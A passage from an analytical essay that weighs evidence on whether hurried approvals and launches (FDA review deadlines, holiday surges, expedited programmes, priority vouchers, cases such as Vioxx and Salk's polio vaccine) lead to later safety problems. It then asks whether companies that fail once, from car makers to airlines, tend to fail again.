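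Both signs reflect the drug more than the review. A boxed warning at approval means that reviewers already know of a serious danger, and priority drugs tend to treat serious illnesses, for which doctors accept more risk. If the officials are right that the later problems cannot be detected during review, another month at the FDA would prevent few of them. But their argument applies less to a badly chosen dose or a carelessly worded label, which more time might well have improved.

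Drugs approved just before a deadline probably have more problems later, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The withdrawal figures of 5.5 and 6.92 are based on too few drugs to be reliable. Carpenter's extended data and Downing's separate study both suggest that these drugs have about twice as many problems as others, although they measure problems differently. It is harder to tell from this kind of data whether the deadline causes the problems, because the approval date depends partly on the drug. Reviewers may approve the easy cases early and still be debating the doubtful ones when the deadline arrives.

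### Christmas, Thanksgiving and the end of the month

In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) looked for rushing unrelated to the official review clock by using public holidays, whose dates don't depend on how doubtful a drug is. December had 15 percent of the year's approvals in the United States, and 21 percent in the combined figures for the European Union, Britain, Japan, China and South Korea, compared with the roughly 8 percent expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. In the United States, the last ten days had about 45 percent more approvals than either of the earlier ten-day periods.

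Cohen and colleagues think that approvals surge because reviewers are clearing their desks before a break. Their best evidence is that the surges follow national customs. Only American approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving. Chinese, Japanese and South Korean approvals rose in the week before Lunar New Year, but American and European ones did not. Official deadlines don't explain this pattern, because each application has its own deadline and review periods differ between countries. An annual quota at the FDA wouldn't explain it either, since the agency's financial year ends in September.

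They then compared reports of adverse events, which are harms that patients, doctors or manufacturers suspect a drug of causing. Among drugs for the same disease approved in the same year, those approved in December had about 20 percent more reports in both the United States and the EU, although the US estimate was only borderline significant. Drugs approved at the end of a month also had more reports. Drugs approved just before Thanksgiving had more reports in the United States but not in Europe, and drugs approved just before Lunar New Year did not have more in either place. The excess therefore appeared before holidays that the reviewers themselves took. No comparable reports were available from Asia.

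The December excess was larger in years when a bigger share of approvals came in December. When that share was 9 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, each December drug had about 10 percent more reports in the United States on average. One would expect this pattern if overloaded reviewers were cutting corners.

Holiday timing still leaves some confounding, because reviewers choose which of the waiting drugs to finish before they leave, and they might have saved the hardest cases for the end of the year. But Cohen and colleagues found that drugs approved in December were no more novel than others in their chemistry or biological targets. Adjusting for market size and priority status didn't remove the excess.

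They also asked whether companies timed applications for their most dangerous drugs so that the decision would come in December. For drugs with known application dates, they calculated when the FDA would have decided if every review had finished on time. Drugs due for a decision in December had no more adverse events than the rest, and if anything slightly fewer. This counts against the idea that companies were exploiting the Christmas rush.

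The same test also raises a problem for the rushing theory, though. If December reviews are lax, and drugs due in December are more likely to be reviewed then, those drugs should show at least some of the excess, but the test did not detect any. The comparison may have been too imprecise to detect it, because many reviews do not finish on time. Part of the result could also be due to differences in the drugs that reviewers chose to finish in December, rather than to haste.

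Many people who suffer a side effect never report it, and an adverse-event report records only a suspicion that the drug was the cause. More importantly, the reports don't show how many people took the drug without any trouble. Cohen and colleagues adjusted for American usage and still found the excess, but such adjustments are approximate. Their main analysis also counts a drug once for each disease it treats, so the simplest comparison has 9,389 observations, although the full sample has only 3,312 American applications. Repeated entries for the same drug carry less information than separate drugs would, so the estimates may look more precise than they are.

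These weaknesses affect the paper's estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. The lower figure starts with 77 December approvals a year in the United States and the EU. An ordinary drug has about 1,200 adverse-event reports, so 20 percent more for each December approval comes to about 18,500 extra reports. About 7.6 percent of American reports involve a death, which gives 1,400 deaths. The calculation assumes that a more careful review would have prevented every extra reported death, which the reports can't establish. It also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. Cohen and colleagues accept that if regulators are normally too cautious, some hurried approvals may do more good than harm.

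The holiday evidence still adds to the deadline studies because it covers different dates, different outcomes and partly different countries. Hard-to-review drugs also have no obvious reason to reach a final decision in the week before Thanksgiving. Anyone who attributes the deadline pattern to difficult drugs alone would have to explain the holiday pattern too.

### Whose haste it was

Regulators made all of these rushed decisions. Before the FDA's review begins, a company has usually spent years on human trials and submitted an application that can run to 100,000 pages. Approving the application on the last day of the tenth month doesn't change its contents or how honestly the company ran its trials.

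The checks that seem to have suffered were also mostly the FDA's. In a 2003 survey by the government's Office of Inspector General, which Carpenter and colleagues cite, FDA staff complained that they had too little time to debate applications and consult outside experts, and described a rush to finish drug labels at the end. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee, a public panel of such experts, than drugs reviewed before the law. Drugs approved in the final two months seemed even less likely to do so, but that difference was significant in only one of two analyses. Labels tell doctors what dose to give, which patients should avoid the drug and which other medicines it may react with, so a rushed review can make a drug more dangerous in use even though its chemistry is the same.

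Reviewers hurried because a target date or a holiday was approaching, not because they had a rival to beat. Companies and patient groups wanted faster approvals, and competition between drug makers may have been part of the reason, but race pressure had little to do with these deadlines. The drug evidence is therefore relevant to whether haste makes a product worse, but not to whether competition causes the haste.

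It is even weaker evidence about the company's later products. The 2012 analysis included each maker's number of previous approvals, and each additional approval was associated with about 3 percent higher odds of a boxed warning, though the result was borderline. But that number measures a company's experience in getting drugs approved, not its safety record.

If a drug's chance of becoming a deadline approval depends mostly on the FDA's workload, careless companies receive these approvals about as often as careful ones, and the likelihood ratio for company-level prediction is close to 1. Careless companies might submit messier applications that take longer to review, which would raise the ratio a little, but neither Carpenter's team nor Cohen's measured this.

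## Fast-track programmes and drugs later withdrawn

The FDA also deliberately speeds up the development or review of some drugs through four formal routes called *expedited programmes*. It publishes which drugs have used them, so when a drug goes on sale, outsiders can already see whether it was expedited.

All four expedited approval programmes are for drugs for serious conditions, according to *Expedited approval programs and potential impact on drug postmarketing safety-related actions*, a literature review by FDA staff members Moureaud, Kidd and Jones.

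| Programme | What the drug must offer | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast track | Treatment for an unmet medical need | More contact with the FDA, which can start reviewing finished parts of an application early |
| Breakthrough therapy | Early clinical evidence of a substantial improvement over existing drugs | The same, plus intensive guidance from senior FDA staff |
| Priority review | A significant improvement in safety or effectiveness | The FDA aims to decide in 6 months instead of 10 |
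| Accelerated approval | A meaningful advantage over existing drugs | The FDA accepts a substitute measure of benefit |

A drug can use several programmes at once, but only accelerated approval lowers the standard of evidence. For example, a company might show that its cancer drug shrinks tumours and test later whether patients live longer. The FDA also accepts some substitute measures in ordinary approvals, such as lower blood pressure, but only if earlier research has firmly tied them to patients' health. Under accelerated approval, the link only has to be reasonably likely, and the company normally has to confirm the benefit after the drug is on sale.

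Accelerated approval is a shortcut because it openly postpones a check. Priority review gives reviewers less time for the same checks, while fast track and breakthrough status mostly change how early and how often the company and the agency talk. If shortcuts cause safety problems and speed alone does not, accelerated approval should have the worst safety record of the four.

### What happened to the drugs afterwards

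Moureaud and colleagues found five studies that compared expedited drugs with others. Downing and colleagues wrote one, which also found more problems among drugs approved near a deadline. Teams led by Mostaghim, Pinnow and Bulatao each wrote one, and Kim, Nair and colleagues wrote the fifth, about cancer drugs. Together, the studies covered approvals from 1997 to 2016.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
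|---|---|---|
| Downing | Accelerated approval against all others | 2.20 times the rate of safety events |
| Mostaghim | Any expedited programme against none | 1.38 times the rate of safety-related label changes, and 1.48 times for the most serious ones |
| Pinnow | Fast track against all others | Odds ratio of 3.21 for a later safety action |
| Kim and Nair | Cancer drugs with accelerated or regular approval | New warnings for 7 of 23 drugs against 1 of 32 |
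| Bulatao | Biologics (drugs made from living cells) with and without accelerated approval | A median of 7 label updates against 2 |

The results of all five studies are in the same direction, but the studies are not independent, because they covered overlapping periods and some of the same drugs appear in several of them. They also counted different things, so Moureaud and colleagues could not combine the results into one estimate.

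Some of the differences are also small in absolute terms. In Mostaghim's study, expedited drugs had 0.94 safety-related label changes per drug each year, compared with 0.68 for other drugs. This is about one extra change per drug every four years, and many label changes are minor. Pinnow's odds ratio is larger but much less certain, with a 95 percent interval from 1.23 to 8.40.

Accelerated approval has the most consistent record of later problems. Priority review cuts four months from the target review time and, as predicted, this did no visible harm, at least for biologics. Bulatao's team found that biologics with priority review had far lower odds of a serious new warning or a withdrawal than those without it (odds ratio 0.11, with a wide interval of 0.01 to 0.92). They also had slightly fewer label updates.

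Fast track does not change the evidence required for approval, yet Pinnow found more safety actions among fast-track drugs. AJMC reported a more recent analysis in which fast-track drugs reached their first safety action in about a fifth of the time that other drugs took, and breakthrough drugs in about a tenth. Early contact with the FDA seems unlikely to make drugs more dangerous, so the drugs that qualify for these programmes probably differ from other drugs.

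### Sicker patients, smaller trials and closer monitoring

Expedited drugs treat serious illnesses, for which doctors tolerate more risk. Many work by new mechanisms, so nobody has decades of experience with similar drugs. They may also come into wide use quickly because nothing else works.

Fan, Chan and colleagues (2022) show how much such differences can matter in *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*. They followed 214 drugs for rare diseases, 84 percent of which had used at least one expedited programme. In a simple comparison, the drugs with priority review had more severe safety events, mostly changes to boxed warnings. But once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, only approval for long-term use and a boxed warning at approval still clearly predicted severe events. FDA officials had also found a boxed warning at approval to be a useful predictor among drugs in general.

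None of the 214 drugs left the market for safety reasons, but that does not prove they were safer than other drugs. A rare side effect is hard to spot when only a few thousand people take a drug, and regulators are reluctant to remove the only treatment for a disease. The maker of the leukaemia drug Iclusig suspended sales in 2013 because of life-threatening blood clots, but sales resumed within two months because the drug's benefits for a narrow group of patients outweighed the danger.

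Researchers might want to adjust for smaller and shorter trials as a difference between drugs, but companies also use such trials to save time, so adjusting for trial size could hide part of the harm caused by rushing. Shepshelovich and Amir (2018), in *Expedited approval of cancer drugs without randomized controlled trials*, describe research in which drugs approved without randomized controlled trials were more likely to need label changes for common side effects. *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics* compared early and updated reports of the same cancer trials and found that the early reports tended to understate how much more harm the new drug did than the alternative. More time before approval would have corrected some of those figures.

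Regulators also watch some expedited drugs more closely. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. By April 2025, 36 of them (69 percent) had had at least one safety action, and 2 had left the market for safety reasons. Of the 13 drugs whose required studies to confirm benefit also had to analyse safety, 12 had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Closer monitoring probably explains some of the difference.

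The drugs that turned out to work also had more safety actions than the ones that did not last:

| What became of the accelerated approval | Drugs | With a safety action |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 33 | 78.8% |
| Withdrawn | 11 | 54.5% |
| Still unresolved | 8 | 50.0% |

The overall difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.14), but the difference in new warnings alone was (P = 0.006). One likely reason for the difference is that doctors kept prescribing the successful drugs, so more patients took them for longer and more side effects were found. Using safety actions to identify reckless approvals would therefore have singled out the successful drugs.

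Mooghali and colleagues had no comparison group of cancer drugs with regular approval, but their results can be roughly compared with those for the 560 new drugs of all kinds in the analysis that AJMC reported. New boxed warnings and FDA safety communications were no more common among the accelerated cancer drugs than among new drugs in general (11.5 against 14.5 percent for boxed warnings, and 7.7 against 13.8 percent for safety communications). Withdrawals were more common, at 3.8 against 1.4 percent, but 3.8 percent is only two drugs. Many of the cancer drugs had been on the market for less time, so their figures may still rise. Even so, most of the 69 percent consists of ordinary warnings, which nearly every widely used drug receives.

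### How often drugs are withdrawn

Safety withdrawals are rare whichever approval route a drug takes. Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, counted them in Canada and collected comparable figures for the United States and Europe. The last row comes from the analysis that AJMC reported.

| Drugs approved | Number | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1975–1999 | 548 | 2.9% |
| Canada, 1990–2009 | 528 | 4.2% |
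| European Union, 1999–2009 | 289 | 5.5% |
| United States, 2001–2019 | 560 | 1.4% |

The rates depend on how long researchers followed the drugs and on what they counted. Lexchin's total of 22 includes two drugs whose benefits did not justify their risks and one with questionable trials. The Canadian rate stayed between 3.9 and 4.4 percent in each five-year period.

The findings are less consistent when boxed warnings are counted along with withdrawals. BioPharma Dive reported an analysis of 748 American drugs in which the two together rose from 21.2 per 100 drugs before the 1992 user-fee law to 26.7 afterwards, while the average review time fell from 34 months to 16. The analysis could not show that faster review caused the rise. Begosh and colleagues had earlier found no significant change in boxed warnings after the same law.

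Even if accelerated approval raised the 1.4 percent risk of withdrawal by the same proportion as Downing found for safety events in general, only about 3 percent of drugs approved this way would be withdrawn.

### The priority vouchers of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the FDA began a pilot programme to review some drugs much faster, in one or two months. The FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, offered vouchers for these reviews to drugs that served national priorities, which included lower prices and American manufacturing as well as unmet medical needs. According to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, these drugs had to meet the same legal standards for approval as any other drug.

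Part of the time saving came from doing work earlier. Companies could submit sections of an application as they finished them, and the FDA planned about two months of preparation before the official clock started. But some checks also seem to have been less thorough. Perrone (2026) reported in *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* that the agency cut its usual 60-day check for missing information to two weeks for Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill, Foundayo. Lilly had asked for one week. According to a person involved in the review, important data about the drug's chemistry appeared to be missing, and a senior official told reviewers they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound.

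Reviewers resisted the timetable in several cases. Reuters reported in January 2026 that they had delayed a decision on Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield by more than a month after a death that the agency considered related to the treatment. They also postponed a decision on Disc Medicine's bitopertin, for a rare blood disorder, because of doubts about the trial data and the risk of abuse. CSPI (2026), a consumer group that wants the FDA to end the programme, listed bitopertin as not approved. It also calculated that the first seven approvals came 3 to 189 days after the FDA announced the voucher, with an average of 102 days. These figures suggest that many decisions missed the promised one or two months, although they don't measure review times, because companies applied at different stages.

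By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, relayed a report that the agency had quietly stopped advancing the programme after Makary left in May. The health department insisted that the programme was continuing. Either way, career scientists had taken back control of the timetable for the nine drugs still waiting.

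It is too early to tell whether the vouchers let dangerous drugs through. The median time to a first safety action was 2.2 years in Mooghali's group, and the median time to withdrawal was about 3.5 years in Lexchin's. There are also only 12 drugs. Even if vouchers tripled the 1.4 percent chance of withdrawal, there would be about a 60 percent chance that none of them would ever be withdrawn.

Foundayo already counts as a voucher drug with a later safety action, because in November 2026, seven months after its approval, the FDA required a new warning about a rare eye condition that can cause permanent vision loss. But the requirement covered every drug of this type, including some that had been on sale for years after ordinary reviews, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026). The evidence on the pill's heart risks has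 been reassuring. In *Lilly's oral GLP-1, Foundayo (orforglipron), demonstrated cardiovascular safety alongside sustained A1C reduction* (2026), the company reported good results from its largest and longest diabetes trial of the drug.

### Three dangerous drugs

Vioxx, Rezulin and Baycol, among the best-known drugs withdrawn in the past few decades, are useful cases for examining what an outsider could have seen at launch.

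Merck's painkiller Vioxx looked like a rushed product. The FDA gave it a priority review and approved it in May 1999, six months after Merck applied and five months after approval of its rival, Celebrex. By then, about 5,000 patients had taken Vioxx in trials, which had shown no clear excess of heart attacks. In March 2000, a trial of about 8,000 patients found at least four times as many heart attacks with Vioxx as with naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, but it withdrew Vioxx in September 2004 after another trial found more heart attacks and strokes with the drug than with a placebo.

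The speed of the review probably made little difference to this outcome. A 12-month review would have ended in November 1999, four months before anyone had the results of the larger trial. Only a larger trial before approval would have revealed the danger in time, and the FDA's ordinary rules did not require one.

The FDA also gave Rezulin, a diabetes drug from Warner-Lambert, a six-month priority review and approved it in January 1997. The drug could destroy the liver. In trials before approval, about 2 percent of patients on Rezulin had liver-enzyme levels more than three times the normal limit, compared with 0.6 percent on a placebo. An FDA medical officer had raised concerns about the drug, and the agency took him off the review. His removal is much better evidence of a shortcut than the length of the review, but the public learned of it only later. Lexchin notes that Rezulin was also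 approved in Canada but never went on sale there because of a dispute over its price.

Baycol's approval would have raised no suspicion. It was the sixth statin, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs, and the FDA approved it in June 1997 after a standard review. It turned out to cause severe muscle breakdown far more often than other statins did, especially at high doses or in combination with another cholesterol drug. The FDA approved the highest dose only in 2000, and Bayer withdrew the drug in August 2001.

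Two of these three drugs had priority review, but so did most of the drugs in the studies that Moureaud and colleagues reviewed. Using priority review as a warning sign would therefore have produced many false alarms, which a list of notorious failures leaves out.

### Two drugs that may not have worked

With Makena and Aduhelm the problem was doubtful benefit, and outsiders could see it from the start. Both drugs had accelerated approval.

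The FDA granted accelerated approval in 2011 to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. One trial had shown fewer births before 37 weeks, which the agency accepted as a substitute for evidence of healthier babies. "Accelerated" referred to the use of this substitute and not to the speed of approval, since the company had first applied in 2006 and the FDA had twice declined to approve the drug. A trial of about 1,700 women, reported in 2019, found no benefit, and the FDA withdrew its approval in 2023.

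Biogen stopped both large trials of its Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm early because they seemed likely to fail. A later analysis found a small benefit in one trial and none in the other, and the FDA's outside advisers overwhelmingly rejected the case for the drug. The FDA still approved it in June 2021 because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. About four in ten patients on the high dose had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, usually without symptoms. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024 for business reasons, before the trial meant to confirm its benefit had finished.

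Neither drug counts as a safety withdrawal, although patients took on the risks of treatment for little or no proven benefit. Accelerated approval is a more useful warning that a drug may fail to show a benefit than that it may have dangerous side effects. Of the 52 cancer drugs that Mooghali and colleagues followed, 11 (21 percent) lost their original approved use, but 33 went on to regular approval.

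### Slow reactions to a warning

The harm from a bad drug depends on how long it stays on sale as well as on how it got there. Lexchin's Canadian dates separate the two periods:

| | Approval to first serious warning | Warning to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | 907 days | 895 days |
| Baycol | 1,244 days | 23 days |
| Median of 11 drugs with a prior warning | 907 days | 329 days |

Vioxx was the tenth most prescribed drug in Canada in 2003, the year after its serious warning, so patients were still being exposed to a danger that the company and the regulator already had reason to suspect. Similarly, Rezulin stayed on the American market until March 2000, although its distributor had stopped selling it in Britain in December 1997. In the meantime, the FDA repeatedly tightened the instructions for liver tests.

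Abbott withdrew its weight-loss drug Meridia, approved in 1997, from the American market in 2010 after a trial found 16 percent more cardiovascular events among patients taking it. BioPharma Dive reports that there had been early signs of heart trouble, but researchers expected the weight loss to make up for it.

Hurried launches and slow withdrawals need different remedies. More testing before approval might have helped with Rezulin's liver damage, whereas faster action on existing evidence would have spared many Vioxx patients. A company may honestly not know about a danger at launch, but it has less excuse for delay once a large trial has found one.

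### Polio in 1955 and Covid-19 in 2020

Vaccine makers hurried to stop epidemics in the 1950s and in 2020, with very different results. Both times they saved months by *overlapping* steps, starting one before the previous one had finished. In the 1950s a charity paid companies to make Jonas Salk's polio vaccine before the results of its field trial were in, and in 2020 governments did the same for Covid-19 vaccines. If a trial fails, the vaccine has to be thrown away, but making it early does not put patients at greater risk.

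The American government also dropped a check when it licensed Salk's polio vaccine on 12 April 1955, within hours of the announcement that the field trial had succeeded. During the trial, the manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and a government laboratory had each tested the batches for live virus. After that, the government mostly relied on the companies' own test records and did not require them to report batches that had failed. A government scientist, Bernice Eddy, had already found live virus in samples from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, but her warning did not stop the licence.

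Some of the vaccine that Cutter sold contained live polio virus. It caused about 40,000 cases of polio, most of them mild, paralysed about 200 people and killed 10. The missing check was meant to detect live virus. Five companies had received licences under the same rules, and Cutter's vaccine caused most of the harm, though Wyeth's also caused some cases. The looser rules allowed any of the five to sell a contaminated batch, but they were not equally likely to do so.

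For the main Covid-19 vaccines, companies combined stages of testing that they would normally run one after another, and the FDA examined data as they arrived. But the companies still ran large randomised trials, with about 44,000 participants for Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine and 30,000 for Moderna's. In September 2020, nine rival developers publicly promised not to seek approval until such a trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. Shared commitments like this can stop competitors from pushing each other into launching untested products.

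The FDA did shorten one check by allowing emergency use once half of the participants had been followed for two months after their last dose, whereas full approval normally required at least six months. The most notable side effect found later was inflammation of the heart, which mainly affected young men. Even in the worst-affected age groups, it occurred in only about one in 10,000 people, so a longer trial of the same size would probably still have missed it. If none of n people in a trial has a side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95 percent confidence). For the roughly 22,000 people who received Pfizer's vaccine in the trial, that is about one in 7,000, and finding anything rarer requires a larger trial. The FDA added a warning about heart inflammation in June 2021, and RAPS's *This Week* later reported that the agency did not plan to add a boxed warning.

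Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, after tests on 76 people and before the most important check, a large trial, had begun. An interim analysis of that trial later put the vaccine's effectiveness at about 92 percent, although outside scientists questioned the data. If the figure is roughly right, the vaccine worked, but Russia's regulators could not have known that when they approved it.

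## Whether a company that failed once fails again

Cutter Laboratories caused most of the harm from polio vaccine in 1955. It may have been more careless than the other manufacturers, or it may just have been unlucky. The third premise of the argument from rushed launches is that such carelessness carries over to a company's later products.

There are two rival hypotheses about what follows a failure. The *persistence* hypothesis is that a failure exposes a stable weakness, such as poor engineering or managers who put deadlines before checks, and that the weakness will cause more failures. The *learning* hypothesis is that failures are expensive and embarrassing enough to make a company fix what caused them.

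Researchers seldom know which launches a company rushed, so almost all the evidence starts from a recall, an accident or a bad inspection. Whether failures repeat is not quite the same question as whether rushing predicts failure, because a company whose rushed product didn't fail has had no failure to learn from.

### How both can be true

Suppose that two invented car companies each have a serious failure:

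| | Recalls per year before | Recalls per year after |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 10 | 8 |
| Company B | 3 | 2 |

Both companies improved, but A still has four times as many recalls as B. A researcher will therefore find learning when comparing each company with its own past (a *within-company* comparison) and persistence when comparing A with B (a *between-company* comparison).

Someone choosing between the two companies' cars needs the between-company comparison. The within-company comparison is more useful to a regulator that wants to know whether recalls make companies safer. Most recall research makes within-company comparisons, so it doesn't directly answer the question observers usually ask after a botched launch.

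### Car makers after large recalls

*The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents* (Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, 2013) followed 27 makes of car in the United States, such as Lexus and Cadillac, from 1995 to 2011. The data covered 459 make-years, 75 of them with no recalls. The study measured the size of a make's recalls in each year as the number of vehicles recalled divided by the previous year's sales.

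When this ratio rose by 1, meaning the make recalled an extra year's worth of cars, its new cars the following year had 0.684 fewer problems per 100 cars in the first 90 days. A year later, the make had 0.879 fewer injuries from vehicle faults per million cars sold, and 0.065 fewer recalls.

These effects are small compared with the averages of about 70 injuries per million cars and 7 recalls a year. A one-standard-deviation rise, equal to about four years' sales, would prevent roughly 4 to 7 injuries per million cars and 0.3 to 0.4 recalls.

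The reliability scores covered all of a make's new models, including those it had not recalled, so Kalaignanam and colleagues interpret the improvement as learning and not just the repair of one defect. Makes that shared more parts and factories between models improved more, perhaps because a solution found for one model was easier to apply to others. Brands that consumers rated poorly also improved more than highly rated ones, which showed no significant improvement.

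The study cannot tell us whether bad makes stay bad. The researchers analysed changes from one year to the next, a technique called *differencing*. Let y be a make's number of recalls in year t, a its lasting average, and u everything that varies from year to year:

yₜ = a + uₜ

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = uₜ − uₜ₋₁

The second equation uses differenced data, which removes each make's lasting average. This is useful for studying learning, because fixed differences between makes can no longer distort the result. But predicting a company's failures depends on those differences. If one make always had three times as many recalls as another, the differenced data would not show it.

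A return to the average could also look like learning. A make that usually has seven recalls a year will sometimes have 12 through bad luck. The next year it will probably have about seven again, even if nobody has fixed anything. In the study, a rise in a make's injuries or recalls tended to precede a fall, which either luck or learning would produce.

Luck is a less convincing explanation for the reliability result. If makes had large recalls in years when their new cars were unusually unreliable, reliability would recover by itself. But larger recalls went with slightly better reliability, and the correlation was only 0.08. This check is crude because it pools all makes and years.

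An experiment can separate repair from luck more clearly. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a programme in which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, assigned some inspections at random. Over the next five years, inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer serious injuries than uninspected ones, or 2.4 fewer each. A return to the average can't explain this difference, because it would have affected both groups equally. Outside scrutiny can therefore prompt real repair, although the effect was modest and the study measured the effect of inspections rather than failures.

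### Who discovers the problem

Companies may learn more from problems they admit to. In *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, Haunschild and Rhee (2004) studied every recall by makers of passenger cars sold in the United States from 1966 to 1999. A company's voluntary recalls reduced its later ordered recalls more than its earlier ordered recalls did. They attribute this at least partly to companies learning less deeply when someone else forces them to act.

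Using regulator-ordered recalls as the outcome weakens this result. A company that starts recalling cars voluntarily on a regular basis leaves fewer recalls for the regulator to order, so its ordered recalls could fall without any drop in defects.

Reputation seems to matter too, but researchers disagree about how. Rhee (2009), in *Does Reputation Contribute to Reducing Organizational Errors?*, found that between 1975 and 1999 car makers with a middling reputation for quality did least to reduce their defects, because they had neither a bad reputation to fix nor a good one to protect. Kalaignanam and colleagues found less improvement among highly rated brands, which they attributed to complacency. The two studies covered different years and measured improvement differently, so both could be right, but neither gives a reliable way to predict which companies will learn.

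### Learning that appears in random data

Some of the evidence that organisations learn from failure may be a statistical artefact. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) examined a standard method that predicts an organisation's next result from its running totals of past successes and failures. Researchers usually conclude that the organisation has learned if a higher total of failures goes with a lower chance of another one.

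Bennett and Snyder tried the method on random data, with 1,000 attempts that each had a 1 percent chance of failure regardless of earlier results. The method still indicated learning, even though none was possible.

In the attempts after an organisation's second failure, up to and including its third, the total of past failures stays at two while the total of past successes grows. This run of attempts ends with a failure by definition, so the failure always comes when the success total is highest. Under this method, past successes therefore appear to make failure more likely. But both totals grow over time while the true failure rate stays flat, so the estimated effect of past failures has to offset that of past successes, and past failures appear to make failure less likely.

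Running totals also drift instead of settling around an average, which makes the usual significance test unreliable. In the random data, the share of results that passed the test was closer to half than to the expected 5 percent.

The researchers then studied American liver transplants from 1989 to 2011, about 1 percent of which ended in the patient's death within a day. Under the standard method, transplant centres appeared to learn from these deaths, but they appeared to learn about twice as much when the researchers assigned the deaths at random in the data.

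A better method, based on whether the previous patient had died rather than on running totals, showed no learning. If anything, an early death made another about 0.7 percentage points more likely at the next transplant, although the estimate is imprecise. Deaths further back generally did not predict another. This looks more like a temporary problem, perhaps a brief shortage of staff or equipment at a centre, than a lasting weakness.

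These results cast some doubt on Haunschild and Rhee's finding, since their study belongs to the same research tradition. But Bennett and Snyder don't discuss that study, and its adjustments may have avoided the problem. Kalaignanam and colleagues used yearly changes rather than running totals, so this criticism doesn't apply to their work.

Researchers who watch organisations at work have generally found less learning than statisticians have. Bennett and Snyder quote observers of hospital nurses who concluded that the hospitals were not learning from everyday errors. The committee that gave Bennett and Snyder the *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* considered such fieldwork more informative than large statistical studies that have not corrected the flaw.

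### How long caution lasts

A company might learn from a failure and later forget. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) developed this idea in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, using two accidents at NASA, which lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and, after years of closer attention to safety, lost Columbia in 2003. They argue that after a serious error an organisation focuses more on safety and less on efficiency or innovation, then gradually shifts back towards those other goals.

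A study described in UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* found that 48 of 146 drug companies had a serious error between 1997 and 2004. Afterwards, these companies applied for fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles about new clinical trials. The effect weakened over time. Staff turnover, new executives, pressure from investors and long periods without an accident can all contribute to companies forgetting past errors.

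Patents and trials are better measures of a company's priorities than of its safety. Some of the extra testing may also have come from regulators, who often require more trials of a drug after a problem. That testing would decline once the required trials finished. The researchers also counted the FDA's refusal to approve a drug as a serious error, along with safety withdrawals and new boxed warnings, but a refusal can mean the regulator caught a problem before anyone was harmed.

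If caution does fade, the time since a failure matters for prediction. A company might be safer one year after a serious failure than it was before, but return to its earlier level of safety within ten years. Studies that follow companies for only a year or two would then find that companies learn from failure, but miss that they lose that caution later.

The record of food companies is also mixed. Between 1994 and 2015, 31 publicly traded companies recalled meat or poultry 170 times in the United States, and Tyson Foods had 36 of those recalls. Companies tended to go longer before their second recall than before their first, and longer before their fourth than before their third. But they went less time before their third than before their second, and the gaps did not steadily lengthen after the fourth. After a recall in the most dangerous category, companies were about half as likely to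 have another soon as they were after one in the middle category, which suggests that they took the worst failures more seriously.

Most recalls after the fourth came within about two years of the previous one. Only companies with a high rate of recalls reach a fifth, sixth or seventh, so the short intervals may reflect the rate these companies had all along rather than a decline in their safety. Some of that rate had little to do with carelessness, since companies that mainly produced meat or poultry had about 2.6 times the risk of more diversified ones.

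### Comparing companies with one another

The missing test is whether companies with a bad record do worse than other companies later on. A simple formula shows what to look for:

expected later result = average + r × (earlier result − average)

The average covers all the companies, and r is the fraction of a company's earlier difference from that average that lasts. If r is 1, a company with five more failures than average should have five more than average next time. A company's past failures don't help predict how it will compare with others if r is 0.

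For large American airlines, r seems to be close to zero. *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*, a review of research from up to 1996, ranks eight of them by a passenger's risk of dying on a randomly chosen flight, with 1 as the safest:

| Airline | 1974–1983 | 1984–1993 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 7 |
| E | 4 | 2 |
| F | 8 | 3 |
| G | 6 | 6 |
| H | 3 | 8 |

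The correlation between the two columns is about −0.57, so the airlines that looked safer in the first decade tended to look more dangerous in the second. With only eight airlines, chance could produce a correlation of this size, but there is no sign that airlines with worse records in the first decade continued to have worse records in the second.

USAir had a particularly sharp reversal. In Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang calculated that its passengers' risk of death from 1987 to 1996 was about five times that of passengers on the other established national airlines. In the previous decade it had been about one-fifth of theirs. Barnett and Wang compare this to 100 people each tossing a fair coin 20 times. Someone will probably get 16 heads, but that person is no more likely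 than anyone else to get 16 heads next time. If all the airlines had been equally safe, there would still be an 11 percent chance that the unluckiest one would do as badly as USAir.

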